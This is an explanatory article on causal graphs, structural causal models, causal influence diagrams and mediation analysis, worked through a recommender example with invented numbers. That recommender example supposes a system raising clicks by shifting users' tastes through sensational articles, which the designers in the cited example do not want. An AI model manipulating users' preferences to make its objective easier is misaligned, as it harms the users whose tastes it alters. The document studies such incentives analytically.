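# Causal graphs of an AI agent's environment: direct and indirect effects of actions

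## How a causal graph represents an agent and its environment

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. The arrows never form a loop, so no variable is its own cause. The idea goes back to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, later did much to turn it into a general mathematical theory of what happens when somebody acts on a system.

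AI researchers use the same diagrams to represent an AI agent and its environment. The agent's action is one of the variables, and the graph shows each route by which the action can affect an outcome. These graphs interest researchers because influence, harm, manipulation and intention are all causal notions, as Everitt, Hammond and colleagues explain in the first post of their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*. For example, the claim that a system manipulated its users includes a claim about cause and effect.

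### The recommender graph

Suppose a recommender system makes a choice, A, about which article to show a user. Reading the article may shift the user's taste, M. The number of clicks that follow, Y, depends on both A and M, because some articles draw clicks from almost anybody and a user whose taste has shifted will click on different things. The graph therefore has three arrows, A → M, M → Y and A → Y. It is adapted from an example in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) about posts, opinions and clicks. The designers in that example want the system to show posts that suit the user's interests, but not to use polarising posts that make the user click more predictably.

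The vocabulary for such graphs comes from family trees. A is a parent of M and Y, which are its descendants. M is a mediator, a variable that lies on a causal path between an action and an outcome.

An arrow from X to Y means only that X can affect Y in at least some circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), X is a parent of Y if there is at least one setting of all the other variables at which changing X from outside would change Y. In the entry's example of a gas grill, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter. Turning up the gas does nothing while nobody presses the igniter, but the arrow from gas to flame is still correct because the gas level affects the flame when someone does.

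Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph is a stronger assumption than drawing one. The recommender graph has no fourth variable with arrows into both M and Y, so the modeller assumes that no outside factor, such as a week of alarming news, both shifts the user's taste and changes how much they click. The modeller cannot check this assumption by observing users. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) examines a three-variable graph with every possible arrow and concludes that no pattern in the data could refute or support it. The recommender graph has the same form, so its credibility depends on what the modeller knows about recommenders and users.

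### Functions and noise

The graph also leaves out direction and amount. It does not record whether a sensational article gives users an appetite for more of the same or puts them off. A structural causal model supplies what is missing. It consists of the graph, a function for each variable that fixes its value from its parents and a noise term, and a probability distribution over the noise terms. For taste and clicks the functions are:

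M = f_M(A, ε_M)

Y = f_Y(A, M, ε_Y)

The noise terms ε_M and ε_Y stand for everything the modeller left out. Everitt and colleagues require them to be independent, which formalizes the assumption that no hidden factor influences both taste and clicks.

All the probability in the model comes from uncertainty about the noise terms. Once they have values, the first function determines the user's taste from the chosen article, and the second determines the clicks from the article and the taste. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) suggests thinking of one complete setting of the noise terms as an individual, and of the distribution over settings as the population. For the recommender, ε_M covers how easily articles sway a particular user, and ε_Y covers how ready that user is to click.

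### Seeing, doing and imagining

Such a model can be used to answer three kinds of question. A garden example from *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt, Richens and colleagues, shows the differences between them more clearly than a recommender does. Mr Jones runs his sprinkler exactly when it is not raining. The grass turns green if it rains or the sprinkler is on, and otherwise stays brown. In the graph, arrows run from rain to both the sprinkler and the grass, and from the sprinkler to the grass.

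A neighbour who sees that the sprinkler is off can infer that it is raining, and so that the grass will be green. This is called seeing, or observation. The probability of green grass given that the sprinkler is off is written P(green | off), and here it is one. To calculate it, she needs only the joint distribution of the variables, which is how often each combination of rain, sprinkler and grass occurs. She could estimate that from a long enough diary, without using the arrows in the graph.

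Now suppose she switches the sprinkler off herself. This intervention, which Pearl writes as do(sprinkler = off), replaces the function that normally determines the sprinkler's state with a constant and leaves every other function unchanged. On the diagram, the arrows into the sprinkler disappear. The sprinkler's state no longer gives any information about the weather, and the grass will be green only if it rains. Intervening on a variable can affect its descendants but not its ancestors, so turning off the sprinkler cannot cause rain.

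Predicting the effect of an intervention requires the causal graph as well as the probabilities, so a record of observations is not enough, however long it is. For sprinkler and grass alone, the same joint distribution can be written as P(sprinkler) × P(grass | sprinkler) or as P(grass) × P(sprinkler | grass). An intervention replaces one factor, and only the direction of the arrow shows which product contains the right factor to replace. The exact functions are not needed, because the probability of each variable given its parents is enough.

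The third kind of question is counterfactual. It is about what a variable would have been under a different action, with the noise terms unchanged. Suppose the sprinkler is on and the grass is green. Would the grass have been green if the sprinkler had been off? *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2023) sets out Pearl's three-step procedure for answering such questions. Abduction uses the evidence to update the noise terms. Here, the sprinkler is on, so it cannot be raining. Action then sets the sprinkler to off, and prediction runs the functions forward with the updated noise. With neither rain nor sprinkler, the grass would have been brown.

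If the neighbour in this garden sees that the sprinkler is off, the grass is certainly green. If the neighbour turns the sprinkler off, the grass is green if it rains. If the neighbour imagines the sprinkler off on a day that was in fact dry, the grass is certainly brown. The counterfactual differs from the observation because it keeps the day dry and assumes that some outside interference turned the sprinkler off, instead of inferring from the sprinkler that the day was wet.

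Answering counterfactual questions requires the whole structural causal model, including its functions and noise. In one population, the recommender's choice between two articles might not affect whether any user clicks. In another, some users might click only if shown the first article, and an equal number only if shown the second. An experiment that assigns articles at random would find the same click rates in both populations. However, a user who clicked on the second article would certainly have clicked on the first in one population, but might not have in the other. As Pearl points out, experimenters cannot settle the question by repeating the trial, because the user has already seen the article. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a more general result, a 2022 proof that observational data leave both interventional and counterfactual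 quantities underdetermined for almost all structural causal models.

### Adding the agent

The notation so far doesn't mark any variable as somebody's choice. The notation for choices comes from decision analysis, a field that helps people and firms decide under uncertainty. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention of influence diagrams to the mid-1970s and describe them as a replacement for unwieldy decision trees. An influence diagram has nodes for decisions and for utilities, the quantities that the decision-maker wants to be high. But in the original diagrams, an arrow between two uncertain quantities meant only that one was relevant to the probability of the other. Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, therefore judged ordinary influence diagrams inadequate for representing causes, and they were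 already using the term "causal influence diagrams" in the 1990s.

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) applied to AI a diagram that combines Howard and Matheson's nodes with Pearl's causal reading of the arrows. The 2021 paper by Everitt, Carey and colleagues refined this approach and changed its purpose. Decision analysts had used influence diagrams to help people choose well, whereas Everitt and colleagues use them to predict how a system trained to maximise some objective will behave, including which variables it has a reason to influence (which they call an instrumental control incentive). More recently, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) used the diagrams to formalise its problem.

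A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node: decisions, usually drawn as rectangles; utilities, often drawn as diamonds; and chance nodes, which cover everything else and are drawn as circles. In the recommender graph, the article A is the decision, taste M is a chance node and clicks Y are the utility. Treating clicks as a utility node is a convenience that some authors object to. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) defines utilities as functions of the variables and keeps them out of the graph, on the ground that the link is constitutive, meaning that the recommender's success at its task consists of clicks and is not caused by them. For a graph with a single utility, the choice makes little practical difference.

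Unlike other arrows, those into a decision show what information the agent has when it chooses. In an example from the 2019 paper, a machine learning system recommends a daily calorie intake to improve the user's fitness. The best intake depends on how active the user is, but the system has only the step count from a fitness tracker. The graph therefore has arrows from activity to both the step count and fitness, and from the step count to the recommendation. It has no arrow from activity to the recommendation because the system cannot measure activity.

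The recommender graph has no arrows into A, so this recommender picks an article without knowing anything about the user. A more realistic version would add the user's reading history, with an arrow into A and probably others into M and Y. It could not add an arrow from M to A, which would close a loop. M is also the user's taste after the article has had its effect, and an agent cannot observe the result of a choice before making it.

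A diagram of this kind still lacks functions. Everitt and colleagues supply them with a structural causal influence model, a structure they credit to a 2002 proposal by the statistician Philip Dawid. It gives a function and a noise term to every chance and utility node. A decision gets a noise term but no function, because how the agent will choose is still open. The agent fills the gap with a policy, the rule by which it chooses its action from what it observes:

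A = π(observations, ε_A)

The noise term lets the agent randomise its choices. An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of the utilities.

Once the policy is specified, every variable has a function, and the result is an ordinary structural causal model. Observation, do() and counterfactuals then work as before. In the garden example, Mr Jones's habit of watering on dry days is a policy, and the arrow from rain to sprinkler represents the information he uses. The analysis above treated this policy as one function among the others. If he tossed a coin each morning instead, the neighbour could no longer infer rain from an idle sprinkler, so her answer to the first question would change. Her answer to the second would stay the same, because after she switches the sprinkler off herself, the grass is green if it rains, whatever rule Mr Jones follows. Records of an agent's behaviour therefore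 reflect both how the environment works and the agent's own habits, and do() separates the two.

The completed model can also be used to compute what Everitt and colleagues call a nested counterfactual. Let a₀ be a default article, used as the baseline for the actual choice, and let a₁ be a sensational one. M(a₁) is the taste that a given user would have after the sensational article. Y(a₀, M(a₁)) is the number of clicks if the same user received the default article but had the taste that the sensational one would have produced. No real user experiences this combination, but the model can compute the result in two passes with the same noise terms. The first pass sets A to a₁ and records the resulting value of M. The second sets A to a₀ and holds M at the recorded value.

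This quantity is artificial, but it is useful for separating the direct and indirect effects of an action. The intervention do(A = a₁) affects clicks along both A → Y and A → M → Y, and the final click count combines the two effects. If the sensational article brought in more clicks than the default would have, we can't tell from the count alone whether it did so directly or by first changing the user's taste.

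## Total, direct and indirect effects, with a worked example

Mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that also goes back to Sewall Wright, estimates how much of an effect is direct and how much comes through mediators. Until the 1990s, most practitioners used linear models, in which every variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, and their definitions did not carry over to other models. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), first published in 2001, gave definitions that apply to any structural causal model.

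All of these definitions compare an action with a default action. Let a₀ again be the default article and a₁ the sensational one.

### The total effect and the controlled direct effect

The total effect is the change in the outcome when the action changes and all its consequences follow:

TE = E[Y(a₁)] − E[Y(a₀)]

Here Y(a₁) is the number of clicks a user would produce after the sensational article, and E is the average over the noise terms, which here means over users. In do-notation, the same quantity is E[Y | do(A = a₁)] − E[Y | do(A = a₀)]. A company could measure it by assigning the two articles to users at random and comparing the average clicks.

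A total effect can be small because large direct and indirect effects oppose each other. The standard example, which Hesslow published in 1976, concerns a birth-control pill that doctors suspect of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also causes thrombosis, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so its direct effect raises the risk while its indirect effect lowers it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pill directly causes 3 extra cases per 10,000 women, and that pregnancy causes 10 extra cases per 10,000 pregnant women. If 30 percent of women would become pregnant without the pill and none with it, the pill also prevents 3 cases per 10,000, and its total effect is zero. If only 10 percent would become pregnant without it, the pill prevents 1 case per 10,000, and its total effect is 2 extra cases.

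The direct effect is the same in both groups. Pearl considers it worth knowing because it reflects a stable biological relationship, whereas the total effect varies with marital status and anything else that influences pregnancy. Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, use the case where the direct and indirect effects cancel exactly to criticize a measure of "causal strength" that can be zero for a set of arrows only if it is zero for every arrow in the set. Such a measure would give the pill a total effect even when taking it does not change anyone's chance of thrombosis.

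The simplest way to isolate a direct effect is to hold the mediator still. The controlled direct effect is the effect of the action on the outcome with the mediator fixed at a chosen value m:

CDE(m) = E[Y(a₁, m)] − E[Y(a₀, m)]

Interventions now set both A and M. The second intervention overrides any effect of the article on the user's taste, so only the direct path A → Y remains. Each value m has its own controlled direct effect, and these effects can differ greatly. A sensational article might draw many extra clicks from users who like such articles and hardly any from other users.

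### The natural direct effect

Fixing the mediator at one value for everybody is often the wrong comparison. Pearl shows this with a drug that has headache as a side effect, which patients treat with aspirin. The aspirin may act on the disease itself, or it may strengthen or weaken the drug. In the graph, the drug affects the disease both directly and through aspirin.

Which effect matters depends on the decision. A health authority that wants to know how much good the drug does, given how patients actually use aspirin, needs the total effect. Doctors deciding whether to encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment need the controlled direct effects with and without it. A manufacturer considering reformulating the drug so that it no longer causes headaches needs to know whether the drug would still work if each patient took only the aspirin they would have taken anyway. Some patients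 would take none and others would take it for unrelated headaches, so no single value of m applies to all of them.

The natural direct effect is the effect of the action with each mediator kept at the value it would have had under the default action:

NDE = E[Y(a₁, M(a₀))] − E[Y(a₀)]

For the recommender, this is the average change in clicks if every user saw the sensational article but had the taste the default article would have left them with. The model determines each user's value of M from a₀ and that user's noise terms, so the value can differ between users and nobody has to choose it.

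The controlled and natural direct effects can differ for the same person. For example, a patient might take aspirin only when treated, and the drug might work for them only in combination with aspirin. With aspirin fixed at a positive dose, the drug cures this patient, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is not zero. The natural direct effect is zero, because without treatment the patient takes no aspirin, and without aspirin the drug does nothing. The reformulated drug would therefore be useless for this patient, but a trial that gave everyone aspirin would not show this.

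Reformulating the drug is also different from setting the variable "headache" to zero. People would still get headaches for other reasons and take aspirin for them. The manufacturer disables only the arrow from drug to headache. Pearl points out that the do() operator cannot express this in the original model, because do() fixes the values of variables and reformulating the drug fixes none. A more detailed model could include a variable for whether the drug causes headaches, but the natural direct effect makes that unnecessary.

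Another example comes from employment law. Pearl quotes a 1996 ruling in which a United States appeals court said the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. Pearl regards his condition for a natural direct effect as a literal translation of that test. With male applicants as the default and their qualifications as the mediator, the natural direct effect is the expected change in the hiring of men if employers treated men's applications as though women had sent them.

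### The natural indirect effect

Fixing the mediator blocks the indirect route and leaves the direct one. Fixing variables can't isolate the indirect effect in the same way, because the direct route is a single arrow with no variable on it to fix. Holding A at a₀ would stop the direct effect, but it would also stop the indirect one, because the user's taste would not change. Setting every user's taste to "shifted" while showing the default article would not work either, because it would include users whose taste the sensational article could never have changed. It would measure the effect of taste on clicks, regardless of how the article affects taste. Pearl's 2000 book treated the indirect effect as a concept without operational meaning.

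His solution a year later was to change the inputs of the functions instead of fixing variables. The function for taste receives a₁ and the function for clicks receives a₀. The natural indirect effect is the effect of moving only the mediators to the values that the new action would have given them:

NIE = E[Y(a₀, M(a₁))] − E[Y(a₀)]

Its first term is the nested counterfactual from the two-pass calculation, the clicks the default article would get from a user whose taste was what the sensational article would have produced. In the drug example, the doctor withholds the drug but gives each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken if treated, so any improvement comes from the aspirin.

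These quantities describe policies that people sometimes carry out. If a firm carries out a decision but conceals it from a competitor who would have reacted, only the natural direct effect remains. The natural indirect effect is what results when the competitor reacts to a decision that the firm has secretly told its own staff to ignore. In the hiring example, a rule that keeps employers from learning an applicant's gender disables the direct arrow, so any remaining difference between men and women must come through qualifications. Someone choosing between that rule and education reform would want to know both effects in advance.

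### The recommender in numbers

The following numbers are an illustration, constructed for the recommender graph. Let A = 0 be the default article and A = 1 the sensational one, and let M = 1 mean that the user has acquired a taste for sensational articles. After the default article, 20 percent of users have that taste, and after the sensational one 60 percent do:

P(M = 1 | A = 0) = 0.2

P(M = 1 | A = 1) = 0.6

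Expected clicks per user depend on both the article and the taste:

| | M = 0 | M = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Default article (A = 0) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sensational article (A = 1) | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The controlled direct effect at each value of M is the difference between the two entries in that column. The sensational article adds 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 clicks at M = 0 and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 clicks at M = 1.

The other effects require averages over taste, including averages for combinations that never occur. To find E[Y(1, M(0))], take the clicks for the sensational article and weight them by the tastes that follow the default one: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30. The same calculation for each pairing of article and taste gives four numbers:

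| | Taste as after the default article | Taste as after the sensational article |
|---|---|---|
| User sees the default article | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| User sees the sensational article | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The total effect compares the two combinations that can happen, and is 0.50 − 0.14 = 0.36. Changing only the article gives a natural direct effect of 0.30 − 0.14 = 0.16, and changing only the taste gives a natural indirect effect of 0.22 − 0.14 = 0.08.

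The general recipe behind these sums goes by the name of the mediation formula:

NDE = Σₘ (E[Y | A = a₁, M = m] − E[Y | A = a₀, M = m]) × P(M = m | A = a₀)

NIE = Σₘ E[Y | A = a₀, M = m] × (P(M = m | A = a₁) − P(M = m | A = a₀))

In the first line, the natural direct effect is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each taste is under the default action. In the example, this gives 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. The second line keeps the article at its default and changes only how common each taste is.

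The formula assumes that the noise terms are independent, a condition that Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) also require in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*. The calculation of 0.30 uses this assumption when it multiplies the share of users who would have M = 1 after the default article by the average clicks of all users at M = 1. If users who already like sensational articles also click more readily for some hidden reason, multiplying those two numbers is not valid, because the average for all users does not represent the users in that share.

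### Why the parts do not add up

Changing the article alone adds 0.16 clicks per user (the natural direct effect), and changing taste alone adds 0.08 (the natural indirect effect). Changing both adds 0.36 (the total effect), which is 0.12 more than the sum of the two. The extra 0.12 is due to interaction between the article and taste, because sensational articles get especially many clicks from people who have acquired a taste for them.

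The first table of clicks shows where the 0.12 comes from. The sensational article adds 0.1 clicks at M = 0 and 0.4 at M = 1, a difference of 0.3. It also raises the share of users at M = 1 by 0.4. The product is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Gao, Li and Luo (2022), in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, give the same term for a single individual with binary variables. Rearranged to match the calculation above, it is

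([Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] − [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)]) × (M(1) − M(0))

The first factor is how much more the sensational article adds when the user has a taste for it than when the user does not. The second factor is zero for any user whose taste does not depend on the article. These users therefore contribute nothing to the 0.12, even if article and taste interact strongly for them.

Interaction can account for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* recounts an example by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie of a drug that activates a protein in the body and then attacks the disease together with it. The drug works, but its natural direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without the activated protein, and its natural indirect effect is zero because the activated protein does nothing without the drug.

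One identity does hold in every model. It uses the indirect effect of the reverse change, from a₁ back to a₀:

TE = NDE − NIE(reverse)

To compute the reverse effect, start with users who have seen the sensational article and have the taste that follows from it, at 0.50 clicks. Leave the article as it is and return their taste to what it would have been after the default article. Clicks fall to 0.30, so the reverse indirect effect is −0.20, and 0.16 − (−0.20) = 0.36. Written out, the identity is

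E[Y(a₁)] − E[Y(a₀)] = (E[Y(a₁, M(a₀))] − E[Y(a₀)]) − (E[Y(a₁, M(a₀))] − E[Y(a₁)])

and the artificial term E[Y(a₁, M(a₀))] cancels. There is a matching identity with the roles exchanged. The direct effect of the reverse change is 0.22 − 0.50 = −0.28, and 0.08 − (−0.28) = 0.36.

Two figures for how much the change in taste contributes are defensible, 0.08 and 0.20. *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014) distinguishes the part of an effect that mediation explains from the part that is owed to it. Mediation explains 0.08, or 22 percent of the total, because the change in taste would have that effect even without the sensational article. The part owed to mediation is 0.20, or 56 percent of the total, which would disappear if the article could no longer change anybody's taste. If the designers in the example by Everitt and colleagues kept the system from shifting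 tastes while still showing the sensational article, clicks per user would drop from 0.50 to 0.30.

In a hypothetical example from Pearl's 2014 article, a training programme raises the rate at which students pass an exam by 0.46 and the share who do more than three hours of homework a week from 40 to 75 percent. The natural direct effect is 0.32 and the natural indirect effect is 0.035. About 30 percent of the improvement would therefore vanish if the programme did not increase homework, but extra homework without the programme would produce less than 8 percent of it. On these numbers, a cheaper scheme that only encouraged homework would fail, even though homework matters a good deal to students on the programme.

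Papers define the natural indirect effect in different ways, so readers have to check which definition is in use. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, and Gao and colleagues define it with the action already at its new value, as E[Y(a₁)] − E[Y(a₁, M(a₀))]. In the recommender example this is 0.20, and adding the natural direct effect gives exactly the total effect of 0.36. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by calling the 0.08 version the "pure" natural indirect effect and the 0.20 version the "total" natural indirect effect.

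Pearl objects to defining the indirect effect so that it and the direct effect must sum to the total. The indirect effect is then redundant, since it is just the total minus the direct effect, and it no longer describes the same change, from a₀ to a₁, as the other effects. The objection is somewhat persuasive if the goal is to compare the two routes from a common starting point. But the additive version is also useful, because it measures the loss from disabling the indirect route. Below, "natural indirect effect" refers to Pearl's definition.

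Another response is to report the interaction separately. *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* (VanderWeele, 2013) splits the larger indirect effect into a pure indirect effect and a mediated interaction. For the recommender, the total effect of 0.36 is then the sum of a direct effect of 0.16, a pure indirect effect of 0.08 and a mediated interaction of 0.12. VanderWeele's *A unification of mediation and interaction*, published a year later, also splits the direct effect. The sensational article would produce 0.10 of the 0.16 even if nobody had a taste for such articles. The other 0.06 comes from its interaction with the taste that 20 percent of users would have had even after the default article (0.3 × 0.2). The total effect now has four parts, 0.36 = 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.12 + 0.08.

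How the 0.16 is divided depends on the reference value chosen for the mediator. If the reference were M = 1 instead of M = 0, the controlled direct effect would be 0.40 and the interaction would be −0.24, which still sum to 0.16. When no value of the mediator is a natural zero, it is hard to conclude much from the split.

### The linear case

In a linear model these complications disappear. Let

M = αA + ε_M

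Y = βA + γM + ε_Y

and let A change from 0 to 1. Taste rises by α whatever the article does to clicks, and each unit of taste adds γ clicks whichever article the user sees. The direct effect is β, and it is the same for every value of m, so the controlled and natural versions coincide. The natural indirect effect is αγ, the product of the coefficients along the path. The total effect is β + αγ. Reversing the change only reverses the signs, which makes the indirect effect of the reverse change −αγ, and the identity reduces to TE = NDE + NIE.

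In the recommender table, the gap between the total effect and the sum of its parts would disappear if the sensational article drew 0.4 clicks at M = 1 instead of 0.7. The article would then add 0.1 clicks at either taste, and a taste for sensational articles would add 0.2 with either article. With α = 0.4, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, the direct effect is 0.1, the indirect effect is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and the total is 0.18. The parts sum to the total because the effects of article and taste on clicks add. The curve relating taste to clicks could have any shape, as long as a change in taste has the same effect on clicks with either article.

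Researchers who learned mediation analysis from linear models could calculate the indirect effect by multiplying α by γ or by subtracting the direct effect from the total. Neither shortcut gives a single answer with the original recommender numbers. Taste adds 0.2 clicks with the default article and 0.5 with the sensational one, so multiplying by 0.4 gives 0.08 or 0.20. Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total gives 0.36 − 0.1 = 0.26 at M = 0 and 0.36 − 0.4 = −0.04 at M = 1. The negative result suggests that changing people's taste reduces clicks, although it increases them for both articles. According to Pearl's 2014 article, attempts to extend the two shortcuts to nonlinear systems produced distorted results that nobody could reconcile.

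### Effects along chosen paths

A single mediator leaves only two routes to separate, but real systems have more. Steen and Vansteelandt discuss a trial in which researchers invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and sent 552 others a booklet of tips. The workshops might improve mental health by helping people find work, by raising their confidence, or by raising their confidence and thereby helping them find work. If re-employment is the mediator of interest, the natural indirect effect covers every path that passes through it, including the one that begins with confidence. The natural direct effect covers all the others, so the path from workshop to confidence to mental health counts as "direct" despite its intermediate step.

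A path-specific effect is the effect of an action carried along a chosen set of paths only. Pearl's construction marks some of the arrows in the graph as selected and then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model with the default action and record the value of every variable.
2. Set the action to its new value and run the functions again, in order. Along a selected arrow, a variable receives its parent's new value. Along any other arrow, it receives the parent's recorded default value.
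3. Subtract the default outcome from the outcome of the second run.

Both runs use the same noise terms. Selecting every arrow gives the total effect. In the original recommender graph, selecting only A → Y gives the natural direct effect, and selecting A → M and M → Y gives the natural indirect effect.

To see the procedure at work on a larger graph, add a variable V to the recommender, the number of visits that the user makes to the site in the following week. The article and the user's taste both influence V, and V influences clicks. There are now four paths from article to clicks: A → Y, A → M → Y, A → V → Y and A → M → V → Y. Take one invented user who acquires the taste exactly when shown the sensational article, and whose behaviour follows these rules:

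M = A

V = 1 + A + M

Y = V × (1 + M) + A

The user visits once, with one extra visit if the article is sensational and another if the user has a taste for such articles. The user clicks once per visit, or twice if they have the taste, and a sensational article adds one extra click overall. With the default article, the user visits once and clicks once. With the sensational article, the user has the taste, so they visit 3 times and click 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 times. The total effect is therefore 7 − 1 = 6 clicks.

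To isolate the path A → M → V → Y, we first compute taste from the new action, which gives M = 1. We then compute visits from the new taste and the default action, so V = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Finally, we compute clicks from the new number of visits and the default values of taste and action, so Y = 2 × 1 + 0 = 2. The default is 1 click, so the path-specific effect is 2 − 1 = 1.

Each of the other three paths alone also has an effect of 1. These four separate effects add up to 4, but the total effect is 6. Even the two paths through taste have a larger effect together than separately. When the user's new taste reaches both visits and clicks, there are 2 visits with 2 clicks each, an effect of 3, whereas the separate effects add up to 2. A claim that a certain share of an effect "runs through" a path therefore needs to specify what the other paths were carrying.

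The calculation for A → M → V → Y used two values of taste at once, M = 1 in the function for visits and M = 0 in the function for clicks. No intervention that fixes M could reproduce this, and fixing V would block the path. Pearl notes that a path-specific effect of this shape can be impossible to compute from data even when all the noise terms are independent, although that assumption is enough to compute the natural direct and indirect effects.

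## Why an effect is direct only relative to the variables chosen

With taste in the recommender graph, the sensational article has a natural direct effect of 0.16 clicks. If the modeller deletes taste, the only arrow left is A → Y, and the direct effect becomes 0.36 clicks, equal to the total effect, although the users and articles are the same. Pearl describes a direct effect as an influence that no other variable in the model mediates, so whether an effect is direct depends on which variables the model includes. An arrow from an action to an outcome means only that no variable in the model lies between them on that route, even though any number of events may lie between them in the world.

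### A switch, a motor and a blade

Suppose a robot presses a switch that starts a cutting machine, and on 30 percent of occasions somebody has a hand in the machine. Let A = 1 if the robot presses the switch, Y = 1 if the machine injures the person, and H = 1 if the hand is there. H is the noise term, and the 30 percent is invented. The simplest model has one function:

Y = A × H

The graph is press → injury. Pressing raises the chance of injury from 0 to 0.3, and the whole effect is direct.

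Now add the electric current, C. The model becomes C = A and Y = C × H. If we hold the current at the value it would have had without the press, pressing the switch injures nobody, so the natural direct effect is zero. The natural indirect effect is 0.3. Adding the motor and then the blade gives the following results:

| Graph | Direct effect of pressing | Total effect of pressing |
|---|---|---|
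| press → injury | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| press → current → injury | 0 | 0.3 |
| press → current → motor → injury | 0 | 0.3 |
| press → current → motor → blade → injury | 0 | 0.3 |

The total effect stays the same because each new variable only splits one function into two that run in sequence. If the robot's arm also struck the person on its way to the switch, adding a variable for the current would make only the electrical part of the effect indirect. The arrow from press to injury would remain until the graph also included a variable for the blow.

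The blade's effect on the injury becomes indirect once the modeller adds a variable for the blade touching the skin. In a sufficiently detailed model, almost every effect of an action is indirect. Even if "the robot did not directly injure anyone" is true of a graph, we may therefore learn very little about the robot from it.

Although the choice of variables is partly subjective, causal graphs are not arbitrary. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations between them are correct. Their paper is mainly about actual causation, the question of which particular event caused which, but the point applies equally to direct effects.

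### Is any choice of variables privileged?

One proposal is to include in the graph the variables that somebody can set separately. This proposal needs care because the usual definition of an intervention is circular. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, a decision is a direct intervention on a variable if the decision affects everything else only through that variable. Checking this requires already knowing the causal relationships.

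Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, illustrate the problem with a box that has several knobs and several voltmeters. Someone who cannot open the box has no independent way to tell whether a knob sets a particular voltage or something upstream of it. They therefore start from a list of actions that count as elementary, and define the causal structure so that each elementary action changes the mechanism of only one variable. For the cutting machine, pulling the plug, jamming the motor and removing the blade are separate actions, so current, motor and blade all belong in the graph. An engineer who can also remove a fuse has reason to add a fourth variable. The proposal ties the graph to what people can do, which is useful for anyone redesigning the machine, but it gives no rule for when to stop adding variables.

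Another option is to include the variables that matter morally. Halpern and Hitchcock cite experiments in which people's moral beliefs affected their causal judgments. They also imagine a serious traffic accident that a traffic engineer blames on the road design, an educator on the driver's training, a sociologist on the pub near the highway and a psychologist on the driver's recent breakup. Halpern and Hitchcock consider all four answers reasonable, and a suitable choice of variables can accommodate each. But a graph built this way cannot independently support a moral verdict, because moral judgments determined which variables it includes.

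A modeller could also include a variable for every choice that another agent controls, such as the competitor's reaction in Pearl's example of the firm. Pearl notes that a coarse model may leave out the agents who carry out a decision and so link the decision directly to its outcome. If a human supervisor had to approve the start of the cutting machine, a graph without the supervisor would give the right total effect but omit the one step at which a person could have refused. This seems a good reason to include the supervisor, but it does not settle whether to include the current, the motor or the blade, which no other agent controls.

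Some sets of variables are plainly bad choices, but none of these proposals identifies a single correct set, and Halpern and Hitchcock deny that nature provides one.

### One variable, several ways of setting it

A controlled direct effect requires someone to fix the mediator, so do(M = m) has to have one meaning. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, show how it can have several. In their hypothetical example, LDL cholesterol tends to cause heart disease and HDL cholesterol tends to prevent it. The probability of heart disease depends on both:

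| | LDL low | LDL high |
|---|---|---|
| HDL low | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| HDL high | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Total cholesterol is medium if exactly one of HDL and LDL is high. A doctor can set it to medium by raising HDL and lowering LDL, which brings the risk to 0.1, or by lowering HDL and raising LDL, which brings it to 0.8. In the example, 20 percent of people have high HDL and, independently, 40 percent have high LDL, which makes the average risk about 0.48. Setting total cholesterol to medium can therefore lower the risk or raise it. Among people observed to have medium cholesterol, the risk is about 0.61, which differs from the result of either intervention.

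A randomised trial would not reveal the problem, because a trial of one drug would give one number, and the data would not show that a drug that works differently could give a very different one. Spirtes and Scheines consider it more honest to report the whole range, to put probabilities on the underlying combinations, or to answer "can't tell".

The ambiguity also depends on which outcome is considered. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on the total: 0.1 if low, 0.3 if medium and 0.8 if high. Setting the total to medium therefore has a definite effect on heart disease. But HDL also causes another disease, with probability 0.2 at low HDL and 0.9 at high HDL, so the same intervention's effect on that disease is still ambiguous.

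The recommender's mediator may have this problem. A taste for sensational articles could be a taste for crime stories or for celebrity rumours. If the two tastes lead to different numbers of clicks, the controlled direct effect at M = 1 has no single value until the modeller specifies which one M = 1 means.

### Variables linked by definition

Putting total cholesterol in the same graph as its parts creates a different problem. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, point out that nobody can set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, because 120 and 70 add up to 190. A standard causal model still allows this intervention, because it allows interventions on any combination of its variables.

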